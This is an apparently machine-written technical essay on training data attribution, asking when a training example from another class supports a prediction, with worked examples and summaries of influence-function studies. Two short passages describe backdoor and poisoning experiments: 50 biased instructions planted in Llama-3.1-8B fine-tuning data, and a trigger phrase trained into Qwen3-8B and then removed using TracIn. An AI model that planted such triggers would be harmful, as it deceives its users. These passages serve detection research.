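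Splitting the dot product into what the two inputs share and how they differ gives the same result. The sum of the two features contributes +0.75 and their difference −0.25, which add up to the uncorrected 0.5. The training loss curves steeply along the sum (1.9) and gently along the difference (0.1). Dividing each part by its curvature gives 0.39 − 2.5, or about −2.1. The correction thus shrinks what most photographs have in common and magnifies the difference between the features. These two photographs are opposites in that difference because the fish has more orange than blue and the dog more blue than orange. A dog with the two values swapped, (1, 0.5), would have a corrected similarity of +2.9 and be a strong opponent.

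With these two inputs, the corrected similarity is negative only if the correlation is strong enough to put the off-diagonal entry of the Hessian above 0.5.

### Ones, sevens and the inverse Hessian

Koh and Liang's model of handwritten 1s and 7s shows the effect of the correction with hundreds of correlated pixels instead of two features. For one test image of a 7, they plotted each training image's full influence score against versions of the score without one or more of its factors.

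Leaving out the training error changed only the sizes of the scores, and made many well-fitted digits look far more influential than they were in the full score. Leaving out the inverse Hessian changed the signs, so that every training 7 looked helpful, although many were harmful in the full score. Koh and Liang chose the test image arbitrarily and report similar trends for other test images.

The paper discusses only the harmful 7s, but the formula treats the two labels symmetrically. If a training 7 raises the loss on the test image, the same training image labelled "1" would lower it. By the same rule, the dogs that supported "fish" in the paper's other experiment must have had a negative corrected similarity to the test fish.

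Kounavis, Dia and Ramazanli (2023), in *On Influence Functions, Classification Influence, Relative Influence, Memorization and Generalization*, prove that this cannot happen under certain conditions in a two-class model with a single linear layer on top of fixed features. If no feature is ever negative and any negative entries in the inverse Hessian are negligible, every example with the same label is a supporter and every example with the other label is an opponent. They left checking whether real models meet these assumptions to future work.

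The strict version of the second assumption conflicts with the first in almost any real dataset. If features are never negative and every pair of them sometimes occurs together, all entries of the Hessian are positive. Multiplying a row of the Hessian by a different column of its inverse must give zero, so that column must contain a negative number. The theorem can therefore apply only where the inverse's negative entries are small enough to ignore, as they may be when features are weakly correlated.

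The sign can also depend on damping, the constant added to the Hessian's diagonal. In the example of the orange fish, a damping of 0.8 brings the corrected similarity to zero, and any larger value makes the dog an opponent. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* describes the extreme case, in which damping far larger than the Hessian reduces the score to little more than an inner product of gradients. Koh and Liang note that damping is equivalent to adding a penalty on the squared weights. The change of sign is therefore a real property of the model if its training included that penalty, but if someone added the damping only to compute the score, the sign may be wrong for the model they trained.

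### Three or more classes: a shared rival

For more classes, it is easiest to begin with the gradient dot product in the last layer. This layer multiplies the features $f$ by a matrix of weights, with one row per class, to produce the class scores. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss for the row of class $k$ is $r_k f$, where $r_k$ is the residual for that class. The inner product of two examples' gradients is therefore

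$$\sum_k \left(r_{\text{test},k}\,f_{\text{test}}\right)^{\top}\left(r_{i,k}\,f_i\right) = \left(r_{\text{test}}^{\top} r_i\right)\left(f_{\text{test}}^{\top} f_i\right),$$

the residual product times the feature product.

*Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2023) uses this formula to compare pairs of examples that share a label with pairs that don't. If the labels are the same, the residuals match in sign for every class, so their product is always positive. If the labels differ, the sign of the product depends on which wrong classes receive the remaining probability.

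Suppose a model gives each photograph probabilities for dog, cat and deer, in that order. It gives a test photograph of a cat (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) and gives a training photograph of a dog (0.6, 0.1, 0.3).

| | Dog | Cat | Deer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual of the test cat | +0.1 | −0.5 | +0.4 | 0 |
| Residual of the training dog | −0.4 | +0.1 | +0.3 | 0 |
| Product | −0.04 | −0.05 | +0.12 | **+0.03** |

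The dog photograph's label pushes the "dog" score up and the "cat" score down, and the cat photograph's label does the opposite. But both labels push the "deer" score down, and this agreement outweighs the conflicts over "dog" and "cat". If the feature product is positive, the dog photograph is a supporter of "cat".

Suppose the model instead confuses the training dog mainly with a cat. With probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the dog's residual is (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1) and the residual product is −0.04 − 0.15 + 0.04 = −0.15. This dog is an opponent, even though its label, the probability of its correct class and its features may all be the same as before.

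A training example from another class can help a prediction even while lowering the correct class's score, if the two examples share a rival class. With a feature product of 1, a gradient step of size 0.1 on the first dog changes the test photograph's class scores by +0.04 for dog, −0.01 for cat and −0.03 for deer. The probability of deer falls from 0.400 to 0.393. Most of that probability goes to dog, which rises from 0.100 to 0.105, but cat also rises slightly, from 0.500 to 0.501. Kernel attribution, which is computed for one class score at a time, would list this dog as evidence against "cat", but the dog is a supporter when measured by its effect on the loss.

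### How much must the errors overlap?

Let $p$ be the probabilities for the test example, whose label is $t$, and $q$ those for a training example with a different label $s$. The residual product is

$$\sum_{k\neq s,t} p_k q_k \;-\; p_s(1-q_s)\;-\;q_t(1-p_t).$$

The sum measures how much the model gives both examples probability on the same classes, other than their two labels. The subtracted terms measure how much the model confuses each example with the other's class. With only two classes, the sum is zero and the residual product is always negative, so a training example from the other class can support the prediction only if the feature product is also negative.

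The sign of the residual product depends on how each example's error is divided among the wrong classes, not on the size of the error. With three classes, and the same division for both examples, the product is positive if less than about 27% of each error falls on the other example's class. With ten classes, it is positive if more than about 34% of each error falls on the same third class and the rest is spread evenly. For comparison, an even spread over all nine wrong classes would put 11% on each.

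Nguyen and colleagues consider a model with $d$ classes that gives both examples' labels the same high probability and every wrong class the same small probability β. The residual product for two examples with different labels is then $-d\beta^2$. With ten classes and a probability of 0.9 for the correct label, that is about −0.0012, compared with +0.011 for two examples with the same label. At a probability of 0.99, both figures are a hundred times smaller. By these formulas, scores between examples of the same class are always larger in magnitude than scores between examples of different classes, but both shrink at the same rate as the model grows more confident. Nguyen and colleagues state instead that the same-class scores remain large.

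They conclude that examples from different classes are nearly unrelated and influence each other randomly. They support this with a language model trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The gradient dot products for pairs of reviews with opposite labels peaked sharply at zero and were positive about as often as negative. For pairs with the same label, the dot products were almost always positive.

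A small change in the predicted probabilities can flip the sign. If the model moved four percentage points of the first dog's probability from deer to cat, giving (0.6, 0.14, 0.26), the residual product would fall from +0.03 to −0.006. But small scores of both signs are not necessarily random. The film reviews had only two classes, so examples with opposite labels could not share a rival class, and a positive last-layer score between them must have come from features that pointed in opposing directions. With many classes, a model's errors are seldom evenly spread. A classifier that often confuses both dogs and cats with deer will tend to produce the same sign for many dog-cat pairs.

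The possible combinations for a last-layer gradient dot product are these:

| Training example | Positive feature product | Negative feature product |
|---|---|---|
| Same label | supporter | opponent |
| Other label, errors mainly on each other's class | opponent | supporter |
| Other label, errors mainly on a shared rival | supporter | opponent |

Many networks set negative features to zero before the last layer, so the feature product cannot be negative. In this score, an example from another class can then support the prediction only through a shared rival.

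TracIn adds up gradient dot products from several checkpoints, and the product for a given pair of examples can change sign during training. A new model might give each of three classes a probability of one third. The residual product of any cat and any dog is then −0.33, however much probability the model later gives to deer for both. If the product ends at +0.03, the early checkpoints can easily keep the total negative, and TracIn will report the dog as an opponent even though one more training step on it would now lower the cat's loss.

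### What changing the label shows

When there are three or more classes, a score that includes the inverse Hessian does not generally split into a residual product and a feature product, because the Hessian mixes classes with features. *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (Geertsema and Geertsema, 2026) gives a more general rule that covers all layers of a network, provided that training has reached a point where the gradient is zero and the Hessian is invertible.

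They consider how a prediction would respond if someone slightly changed a training label, for example from 100% dog to 99% dog and 1% deer. Take the prediction to be the logarithm of the probability of "cat", which is minus the loss on the test photograph. Let $J_k$ be its response, per unit, when the training label's share of class $k$ goes up. For a training example with label $s$ and probabilities $q$, the influence is

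$$(1-q_s)\left[J_s-\sum_{k\neq s}\frac{q_k}{1-q_s}\,J_k\right].$$

Only the example's own class has a positive weight. Every other class has a negative weight, proportional to how strongly the model confuses the example with that class. With two classes, the rule reduces to the one for logistic regression.

So removing an example has the same effect, to a first approximation, as replacing its label with the model's own probabilities. Removing the first dog is like relabelling it 60% dog, 10% cat and 30% deer. Most of the probability that "dog" loses goes to "deer", the strongest competing class for the test cat, so the loss on the test cat rises. Removing the dog that the model confuses with a cat is like relabelling it 60% dog, 30% cat and 10% deer. Most of the probability then goes to "cat", so the loss on the test cat falls.

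Geertsema and Geertsema compared predicted responses with the results of actual refitting for a small network trained on 2,000 handwritten digits. In each of five runs, they made 20 random label changes, continued training from the existing weights until the model settled again, and recorded the class scores of test images. The predictions accounted for 92% of the variation in a typical test image's response. This is good evidence that the formula builds its scores from accurate responses to label changes, but the experiment did not count cross-class supporters. The typical training digit had a probability of about 0.92 for its own class, so the factor $1-q_s$ was about 0.08, which keeps the influence of most examples small, whether positive or negative.

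### What the last layer leaves out

The feature product treats the features as fixed, but training on the dog also changes the earlier layers that compute them. For the whole network, the gradient dot product becomes

$$r_{\text{test}}^{\top}\,K(x_{\text{test}},x_i)\,r_i ,$$

where $K$ is a table with one row and one column per class. Each entry is the inner product of two gradients, one for a class score of the test input and one for a class score of the training input. In the last layer each class has its own weights, so $K$ has the feature product along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Earlier layers serve all the classes at once, so a step that raises the dog score for one photograph may also raise the cat score for another.

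These extra entries can reverse the sign of the score. Suppose the table $K$ has ones on the diagonal, and the two entries that link dog and cat are $c$ instead of zero. The score of the dog with a residual product of −0.15 then becomes −0.15 + 0.23$c$, which is positive when $c$ exceeds about 0.65. This dog would then be a supporter in the network as a whole, although it is an opponent when only the last layer is considered.

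*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) interprets $K$ as a measure of how similar two inputs are to a particular model. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) notes that $K$ can change during training and stays almost constant only in very wide networks with suitable starting weights and very small training steps. A derivation that assumes fixed features misses this change, including any support that arises because the model learns a shared representation for two classes.

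Nguyen and colleagues justify their focus on the last layer by citing earlier comparisons in which its gradients worked about as well as the full network's. Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, found otherwise for a small network that sorted news articles into four categories. They removed a test article's strongest supporters or opponents, retrained the network and measured the change in its output for the correct category. Removing supporters should lower that output, and removing opponents should raise it.

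| Layers used for the score | Change after removing supporters | Change after removing opponents |
|---|---|---|
| First | −0.077 | +0.045 |
| Last | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All | −0.065 | +0.046 |

Removing the opponents, the training examples that the last-layer score ranked as most harmful, made the prediction worse, so on average these examples had been helping. A last-layer score can therefore have the wrong sign even for the examples it ranks as most harmful. The result does not separate articles by category.

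Yeh and colleagues recommended the first layer instead, which in a language model stores a list of numbers for each word. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, disagree. They added noise to the training data of four larger language models, removed the 30% of examples with the lowest scores and retrained. Scores from the middle layers were generally the better guide to what to remove. They measured accuracy after filtering, not the effect on single predictions, so their result does not show which layer gives a cross-class supporter its correct sign. They also warn that contributions from different layers can cancel when added together. A dog example may support a "cat" prediction through one layer and oppose it through another, so its overall sign depends on which layers the score includes.

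## Are these influences real or produced by the scoring method?

The formulas show that a training example with another label can lower the loss, but the examples an attribution method lists as cross-class supporters may not have done so. Many cross-class scores are so close to zero that a small error reverses their sign, and an example's score can differ widely between training runs. Retraining can resolve some of these doubts, although its results are also noisy.

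### Scores close to zero

Nguyen and colleagues argue that influence between classes is largely random. They base this partly on the film reviews, where the gradient dot products between reviews with opposite labels clustered around zero, some positive and some negative. They report the same pattern for pairs of sentences and pairs of computer programs. In their explanation, either factor of the last-layer product can change sign when the labels differ, although with two classes only the feature product can.

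However, an even split between positive and negative products does not show that any particular product is random, because a pair of reviews might have a small positive product in every training run. To find out, someone would have to retrain the model and check whether the same pairs change sign.

Nguyen and colleagues used this observation to build a method for finding labelling errors. The usual method averages each training example's influence over a clean reference set and flags the examples with the lowest averages. Their method averages over each class separately and scores the example by its lowest class average. They reason that a mislabelled example does the most harm to its true class, while its effects on other classes mainly add noise. The method takes the minimum because the true class isn't known in advance.

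Suppose a photograph of a car has the label "truck", and its average influence is −0.6 on clean cars, +0.2 on clean trucks and +0.1 on clean dogs. A correctly labelled photograph of a car has averages of +0.2, −0.2 and −0.3 on the same classes. Both photographs have an overall average of −0.1, so the usual method, which uses that average, cannot separate them. The class-based method uses the lowest class average, which is −0.6 for the mislabelled photograph and −0.3 for the other, so it ranks the mislabelled one as more harmful.

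To test the method, Nguyen and colleagues changed some of the labels at random, trained language models on the altered data and used 50 clean reference examples per class. Over five random seeds, the class-based versions of the gradient dot product, influence functions and TracIn found errors more accurately than the ordinary versions, and their accuracy varied less. In labelling names in news text, the ordinary dot product gave positive scores to a substantial share of the wrongly labelled words, while the class-based scores of these words were almost all negative.

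The gradient cosine did not improve. Nguyen and colleagues explain that most of the noise comes from a few reference examples with very large gradients, which the cosine already scales down. This suggests that unequal gradient lengths cause much of the problem, not only random signs. The experiments support ignoring other classes when looking for errors, but they don't rule out cross-class influence. An example could help some test photographs of another class and hurt others, and an average over the class would hide both effects.

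### Changes from one training run to the next

Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, measured how much scores change when the training data stays the same. They trained small networks to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, using 1,000 training images. For each of 200 test images, they scored every training image under two models that differed only in their starting weights, the order of the data or the batch size (the number of examples per training step). They then correlated the two sets of scores. Using four seeds gave them six pairs of models to average over.

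| Score | Different starting weights | Different data order | Different batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Influence function | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| TracIn, from checkpoints | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Influence-function scores barely matched from one training run to the next, and the same was true of scores from leave-one-out retraining, which is supposed to be the standard for judging them. When two runs differed only in their starting weights, the top tenths of their leave-one-out rankings shared about 19% of their images, compared with 10% expected by chance. On a second task, distinguishing the letters A and B, the correlation between runs was below 0.02 for both scores.

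A score can be stable without being accurate. In a two-class task, a score that only separated training images by label would barely change between runs, but it wouldn't measure the effect of any particular image. Karthikeyan and Søgaard found that the most stable scores were the worst at detecting training images that an attacker had planted. The networks were also at least 95% accurate, so most test losses were probably near zero and one training image could hardly change them.

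Karthikeyan and Søgaard recommend averaging an example's scores over many trained models. By that standard, a positive score from a single trained model is weak evidence that an example supports a prediction, whatever the example's label.

### High-loss examples at the top of every ranking

A stable ranking can still mislead if the same few examples are at the top for every test input. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) introduced relative influence in *RelatIF* to deal with this. They had noticed that the training examples with the highest influence scores were often outliers or mislabelled. For example, one of their networks correctly classified the surname Vasyukov as Russian, but the training examples that most supported this prediction, according to influence functions, were all Russian names that the network misclassified as Japanese, such as Jugai and Bakai.

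Relative influence compares an example's effect on one prediction with its effect on the model as a whole. Barshan and colleagues look for the training example whose reweighting would change the test loss most, given a fixed limit on how much the model may change. If the limit applies to the parameters, the solution is to divide the influence score by the length of $H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i)$. If it applies to the expected change in the losses, the score becomes

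$$\frac{I(z_i, z_{\text{test}})}{\sqrt{I(z_i, z_i)}},$$

which is influence divided by the square root of self-influence. An example with an influence of 0.9 and a self-influence of 9 then scores 0.3. It ranks below an example with an influence of 0.5 and a self-influence of 1, which keeps its score of 0.5. With this correction, the top supporters of "Vasyukov" all ended in "kov".

Barshan and colleagues counted how many different training images ranked first for at least one of 10,000 test images. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the count was only 2,279 with influence functions, and the network gave those images' recorded labels an average probability of 0.43. With relative influence, the count was 8,336 and the average probability was 0.93. Repetition alone produces supporters from other classes. For example, if one training image ranked first for every image in a test set with ten equally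 common classes, its label would differ from those of nine in ten test images.

However, the influence of these high-loss examples was real. For each of 100 test digits, Barshan and colleagues removed the top-scoring supporting example and retrained a logistic regression model with the same seed.

| Top supporter chosen by | Rise in test loss | Combined change in training losses |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.0106 | 0.879 |
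| Relative influence (self-influence version) | 0.0086 | 0.068 |
| Closest image | 0.0048 | 0.044 |

The images chosen by influence functions supported the predictions at least as strongly as those chosen by relative influence. They also changed the model's losses on many other images, so their support was real but not specific to the test digit. Relative influence divides each score by a positive number, which lowers the rank of these images but doesn't change the sign of any score, so a supporting image from another class still has a supporting score.

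### Agreement with retraining

Koh and Liang had already checked their estimates by retraining models. For a misclassified digit, they took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence, positive or negative, removed each one in turn and retrained a logistic regression model. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. When they repeated the test with a small convolutional network and its 100 most influential images, the correlation was 0.86.

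Koh and Liang's network had only 2,616 parameters. After removing an image, they continued training from the existing weights for 30,000 steps instead of retraining from scratch. This avoids the variation between random starts that Karthikeyan and Søgaard measured, but it tests only the narrower claim that influence functions predict how an already trained model changes when training continues without an example. The comparison also covered only the most extreme scores and did not separate images by label.

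Later defences of influence functions rest on this narrower claim. As *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) recounts, Bae and colleagues showed that practical influence functions can track a "proximal" response, roughly how the model would change if it had to stay close to its present state. This response is meaningful even where the estimates disagree with leave-one-out retraining. Schioppa and colleagues examined why the assumptions behind the leave-one-out interpretation fail for deep networks. On this view, a positive score can correctly describe one trained model but poorly predict the result of retraining from scratch without the example.

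### Influence as a distribution over training runs

Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude instead from the instability that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy." They treat the loss on a test example as random, with a distribution that depends on whether a given training example is present or absent. Influence is then a difference between the two distributions, and a supporter is an example whose absence raises the average loss.

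Random variation between training runs can be far larger than the effect of a single training example. Suppose the average loss on a cat photograph is 0.36 with the example and 0.38 without it, and the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference of 0.02 reaches twice its standard error only after about 200 runs with the example and 200 without it. Two studies with four runs each could easily get opposite signs, even though the example does support the prediction.

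The average may also miss part of an example's effect. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training point whose removal changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs. Such a point would barely count as a supporter if scored by the average alone.

Their derivation of influence functions is a reason to trust the formula for this purpose, but it assumes long training, shrinking steps and other conditions on the loss. It also leaves out a component along directions in which the loss is flat. When they trained a network to predict the strength of concrete, the correlation between influence functions and direct differentiation through the training steps reached about 90% late in training. This supports the formula on a small problem, but a large network whose training stops early may not meet the derivation's conditions.

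*F-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) turns the comparison into a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that a model's training data included a given example, and the alternative is that it did not. The example is influential if a test based on the loss can easily distinguish the two. This depends on how the example's effect varies between training runs, as well as on its average. Suppose removing one example always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs and has no effect in the rest. The average effects are equal, but someone who retrains once will usually see only the first.

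Every such test has a false-alarm rate α and a miss rate β, and lowering one tends to raise the other. Panda and colleagues prove that for training made up of many similar steps, the trade-off approaches the one between two normal distributions with equal spread. One number then describes it:

$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)-\Phi^{-1}(\beta),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. The size of μ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and its sign gives the direction of the influence. For the cat photograph, with normally distributed losses, the distance is 0.02/0.1 = 0.2. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test would recognise a run without the example only about 7% of the time. A weak cross-class supporter can therefore have a real average effect that is almost undetectable in any single run.

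Estimating μ directly would take hundreds of training runs, so f-INE uses the steps of one run instead. After each pass through the data, it computes gradient dot products between the test example and two random batches, one with the training example and one without it. It subtracts a second model's corresponding values to remove shared trends. It then calculates μ at many thresholds and keeps the one with the largest absolute value.

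Panda and colleagues applied f-INE to Llama-3.1-8B, a language model they had fine-tuned on data containing 50 biased instructions about a political topic. Over three seeds, f-INE's scores varied 64% less, relative to their size, than those of LESS, a version of TracIn for language models. The first 20% of f-INE's ranking contained over 60% of the biased instructions about Joe Biden, compared with 44% for LESS. But steps within one run are only a substitute for separate runs, and choosing the largest of many estimates tends to exaggerate weak effects. A nonzero μ from f-INE therefore does not prove that a particular cross-class supporter is real.

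### Different scores for different questions

Influence scores can disagree even without noise or approximation error. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that an influence score is defined only once three choices are fixed: the behaviour it explains, the change to the training data, and how the model responds. Earlier critics mostly blamed approximation error. Basu and colleagues, for instance, found that the accuracy of influence functions depends on a network's depth and regularisation. Li and colleagues separate such errors from disagreements between scores that measure different things.

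The researchers used logistic regression on small pictures of clothing in ten classes, where they could compute most of the scores almost exactly. They then varied one choice at a time. Kendall's τ measures how closely two rankings agree, and is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Comparison | Kendall's τ | Scores with the same sign |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step and five steps | 0.957 | 99% |
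| One gradient step and refitting (inverse Hessian) | 0.043 | 52% |
| Effect on the loss and effect on the class score | 0.408 | 57% |
| Removing an example and giving it slightly more weight | 0.980 | 78% |

The second row matters most for cross-class supporters. The sign of an example's influence after one gradient step matched its sign after refitting barely more often than chance. The rate was almost the same, 53%, for a small neural network trained on CIFAR-10. The invented dog example, which opposed "fish" after one step but supported it after refitting, illustrates such a mismatch. Li and colleagues did not report the pairs by label, but with ten classes most pairs probably had different labels. TracIn and influence functions may therefore produce very different lists of cross-class supporters, even if both lists are correct.

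In the last row, the two rankings were nearly identical, yet more than a fifth of the signs differed. This can happen if all the scores shift by a similar amount, which preserves their order but moves some of them across zero. A researcher who validates a method only by its rankings could therefore misjudge which examples are supporters.

Li and colleagues next tested how much these choices matter for finding wrong labels. They trained ResNet-18, an image network, on 45,000 CIFAR-10 photographs after corrupting 20% of the labels, then ranked the photographs by how much each was estimated to harm the network's predictions on 5,000 clean ones. They estimated harm separately for the loss, the score of the correct class, and the margin between that score and the highest rival score. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is about 0.20 for a random order and 1 for a perfect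 one, and the share of actual errors in the top tenth of the ranking. The influence functions here use an approximate inverse Hessian.

| Method | Behaviour | Area under the curve | Errors in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | loss | 0.401 | 51% |
| | class score | 0.345 | 39% |
| | margin | 0.402 | 51% |
| TracIn | loss | 0.349 | 54% |
| | class score | 0.602 | 83% |
| | margin | 0.468 | 70% |
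| Influence function | loss | 0.535 | 65% |
| | class score | 0.421 | 49% |
| | margin | 0.587 | 78% |
| Similarity of features | none | 0.216 | 22% |
| Random order | none | 0.198 | 20% |

Replacing the loss with the class score made TracIn much better at finding wrong labels but made influence functions worse. No behaviour was best for every method, and the loss, the usual choice, was not the best for any of them. Better detection does not make the class score a better measure of support. A training example from another class can support a prediction by lowering the score of a shared rival class while also lowering the correct class's score, so the class score may give its influence the wrong sign.

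### A removal test

Removing a whole group of cross-class supporters would test their influence more directly. A group has a larger effect than one example, and removing similar examples together avoids the problem that arises when only one of two near-identical photographs is removed and the other makes up for its loss. Li and colleagues made a similar comparison for a different purpose. They fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 questions, 500 of which trained it to give a wrong answer when a trigger phrase appeared in a certain context. The model gave the wrong answer to 81% of such prompts. When they removed the 500 examples that TracIn ranked highest for the answer's score and retrained the model, the rate fell to 5%, whereas removing 500 random examples left it at 81%.

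To test whether cross-class supporters have a real influence, a researcher could take a set of correctly classified test photographs and average each training example's score over several models. For each photograph, the researcher would remove the 100 strongest supporters that have a different label. The researcher should measure the effect with models that weren't used to choose those examples, because some examples will have high scores only by chance.

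The random groups need to match the chosen group in size, labels and training loss. Otherwise, a difference might arise only because the chosen group contained more deer, or more of the high-loss examples that affect every prediction. Several random groups are needed because a single group might happen to include important examples.

The researcher would then retrain from scratch with many seeds after each removal and compare the average losses. If the loss varies with a standard deviation of 0.1 and removing the chosen group raises it by 0.1 more than a random removal does, eight runs of each kind make the difference twice its standard error. Smaller effects need many more runs. In Li and colleagues' experiment with corrupted labels, removing a random 1% of the photographs lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, while removing a random 10% lowered it by only 1.7. Each figure was an average over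 three seeds, and the smaller drop from the larger removal suggests that variation between runs was as large as many of the effects they were comparing.

If removing the chosen examples raises the loss more than removing the matched random ones, the group as a whole did support the prediction. A similar rise on unrelated test photographs would mean the support was general, as with Barshan and colleagues' high-loss digits. If both removals have the same effect, the scores may be wrong, or other training examples may provide the same support. Removing a larger group would help distinguish these explanations. A fall in the loss would mean the group had opposed the prediction. A clear rise would not show that every member supported the prediction, but the researcher could split the group in half and repeat the test on each part.

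## When do shared features explain the support?

A training photograph of a dog might help a model recognise cats by teaching it to detect fur. According to this shared-feature hypothesis, an example from another class supports a prediction by improving a feature that both classes use.

If that is right, the support should change during training. While a model still confuses animals with vehicles, training on a dog photograph should help it recognise cats. Once the model can separate animals from vehicles and has to learn to tell cats from dogs, the same photograph should start to make its cat predictions worse. The support should also be strongest between related classes, or at least between classes that share a shape, colour or texture.

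An invented classifier with the classes dog, cat, car and truck shows how the sign of the whole-network gradient dot product, $r_{\text{test}}^{\top}K r_i$, can change. The matrix $K$ links the class scores of the two photographs. Its entries are 1 between a class and itself, 0.6 between dog and cat and between car and truck, and 0 elsewhere. The table shows the dot product for a training dog and a test cat when the model gives both photographs the same probabilities.

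| Stage of training | Probabilities (dog, cat, car, truck) | From each class's link to itself | From the dog–cat and car–truck links | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No classes separated yet | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | −0.25 | +0.45 | +0.20 |
| Animals separated from vehicles | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | −0.50 | +0.30 | −0.20 |

At first, training on the dog photograph mainly raises the model's scores for animal classes, which helps the cat prediction. Later, the model has only the difference between dogs and cats left to learn, and the two labels conflict on that difference.

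By contrast, support through a shared rival class can begin only once the model's remaining errors on both photographs fall mainly on the same third class.

### A network that learns a family tree

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, tested the prediction about timing on a network small enough to analyse exactly. Their data describes eight living things, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. The eight divide into animals and plants, the animals into mammals and birds, and the mammals into dog and cat. The input only identifies the object, and the network has to output which of 15 features that object has.

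The network is linear, with two layers and 50 hidden units, and it minimises the squared error of the features instead of classifying. The targets for "dog" and "sparrow" partly overlap because both are animals, whereas the labels of an ordinary classifier have nothing in common. This overlap makes sharing easier than it would be in a classifier.

Such a network learns broad distinctions before fine ones. Each distinction has a strength $s$ in the data, and the network's grasp of it grows from a small starting value $g_0$ as

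$$g(t)=\frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau}-1+s/g_0},$$

where τ sets the speed of learning. The network is halfway there at about $t=\frac{\tau}{2s}\ln(s/g_0)$, so it learns strong distinctions sooner. Suppose each of the 15 features marks one branch of the family tree, with a value of 1 or 0. The strengths are then about 2.65 for animals against plants, 1.73 for mammals against birds and 1 for dog against cat. Leaving aside the logarithm, which changes little, the second distinction takes about 1.5 times as long as the first, and the third about 2.6 times as long.

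### Influence as a covariance of losses

Ordinary influence functions assume that training has finished, so they are a poor tool for following influence during training. Lee and colleagues used the Bayesian influence function instead, in the version that Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, developed for neural networks. It starts from one checkpoint and generates many slightly different versions of it by taking noisy training steps while pulling the parameters back towards the checkpoint. For each version $w$, it records the loss on both examples. With the sign converted so that supporters have positive scores, the influence is

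$$I_{\text{BIF}}(z_i,z_{\text{test}})=\operatorname{Cov}_w\big[L(z_i;w),\,L(z_{\text{test}};w)\big].$$

Suppose three versions of the model have losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 on the dog and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on the sparrow. The covariance is +0.02, so the dog is a supporter. Giving the dog more weight in training would favour the versions that fit it well, and these also fit the sparrow well. The method needs no inverse Hessian, and Kreer and colleagues show that its leading term is the ordinary influence function for models with a single well-defined minimum.

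### The dog and the sparrow

While the network was learning to separate animals from plants, the dog supported the sparrow and opposed the pine. When the network began to separate mammals from birds, the dog began to oppose the sparrow. The dog supported the cat for longer, and began to oppose it when the network started to tell the two apart. The dog's opposition to each object peaked around the time the network's internal representations of the dog and that object split.

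A rough calculation shows why the dog starts to increase the error on the sparrow. Suppose the network has learned what animals have in common but predicts the average label of two mammals and two birds for every animal. It then gives the sparrow 0.5 for "mammal" and 0.5 for "bird", a squared error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Without the dog, the average is one third mammal and two thirds bird, and the sparrow's error falls to about 0.22. The dog shifts the shared prediction towards "mammal" until the network learns a separate prediction for birds.

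Lee and colleagues also give a general argument that influence should change between stages of learning. If a fraction π of the sampled versions are still in the old stage and the rest are in the new one, the covariance gains a term, $\pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta_i\,\Delta_{\text{test}}$, where each Δ is the drop in one example's average loss from the old stage to the new. The term is largest when half the versions are in each stage. But separating mammals from birds lowers the loss on both the dog and the sparrow, so this term alone would make the dog a supporter. The dog's opposition must come from the covariance within each stage, as the rough calculation suggests.

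Lee and colleagues checked the scores by removing one object at a time, retraining the network and comparing the losses on the other objects throughout training. Removing the dog showed the same pattern of help followed by harm, and so did a formula they derived for this kind of network. The close match with the Bayesian scores is less impressive than it looks, because they displayed the sampling settings that agreed best with retraining. The change from help to harm is still real in this network, because the retraining result doesn't depend on those settings. The effect is also much easier to see here because removing one object in eight is a far larger change than removing one photograph from 50,000.

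### Removing the dog for a short time

If the dog's role changes during training, the effect of briefly removing it should depend on the timing of the removal. Lee and colleagues removed it for 100 epochs (passes through the data) at a time, starting at different points in a 10,000-epoch run. They added up the change in another object's loss during those 100 epochs.

Removing the dog hurt the prediction for the cat most around epoch 3,000 and helped it most around epoch 6,000. The critical period for the sparrow came earlier, as we would expect if the network separates mammals from birds before it separates dogs from cats. These results show the dog's immediate effect at each stage, but not whether removing it briefly would change the finished network.

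### Brackets in a language model

Lee and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. They computed influence between tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and averaged it by token type. Very early in training, left delimiters such as "(" and right delimiters such as ")" supported each other. This relationship soon reversed as the model learned to distinguish the two. The model may have first learned where brackets of any kind tend to occur, and only then which kind belongs where.

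As training went on, the opening and closing forms of the same bracket type came to support each other for curly, square and angle brackets, but not for parentheses. The average over all delimiters hid this difference.

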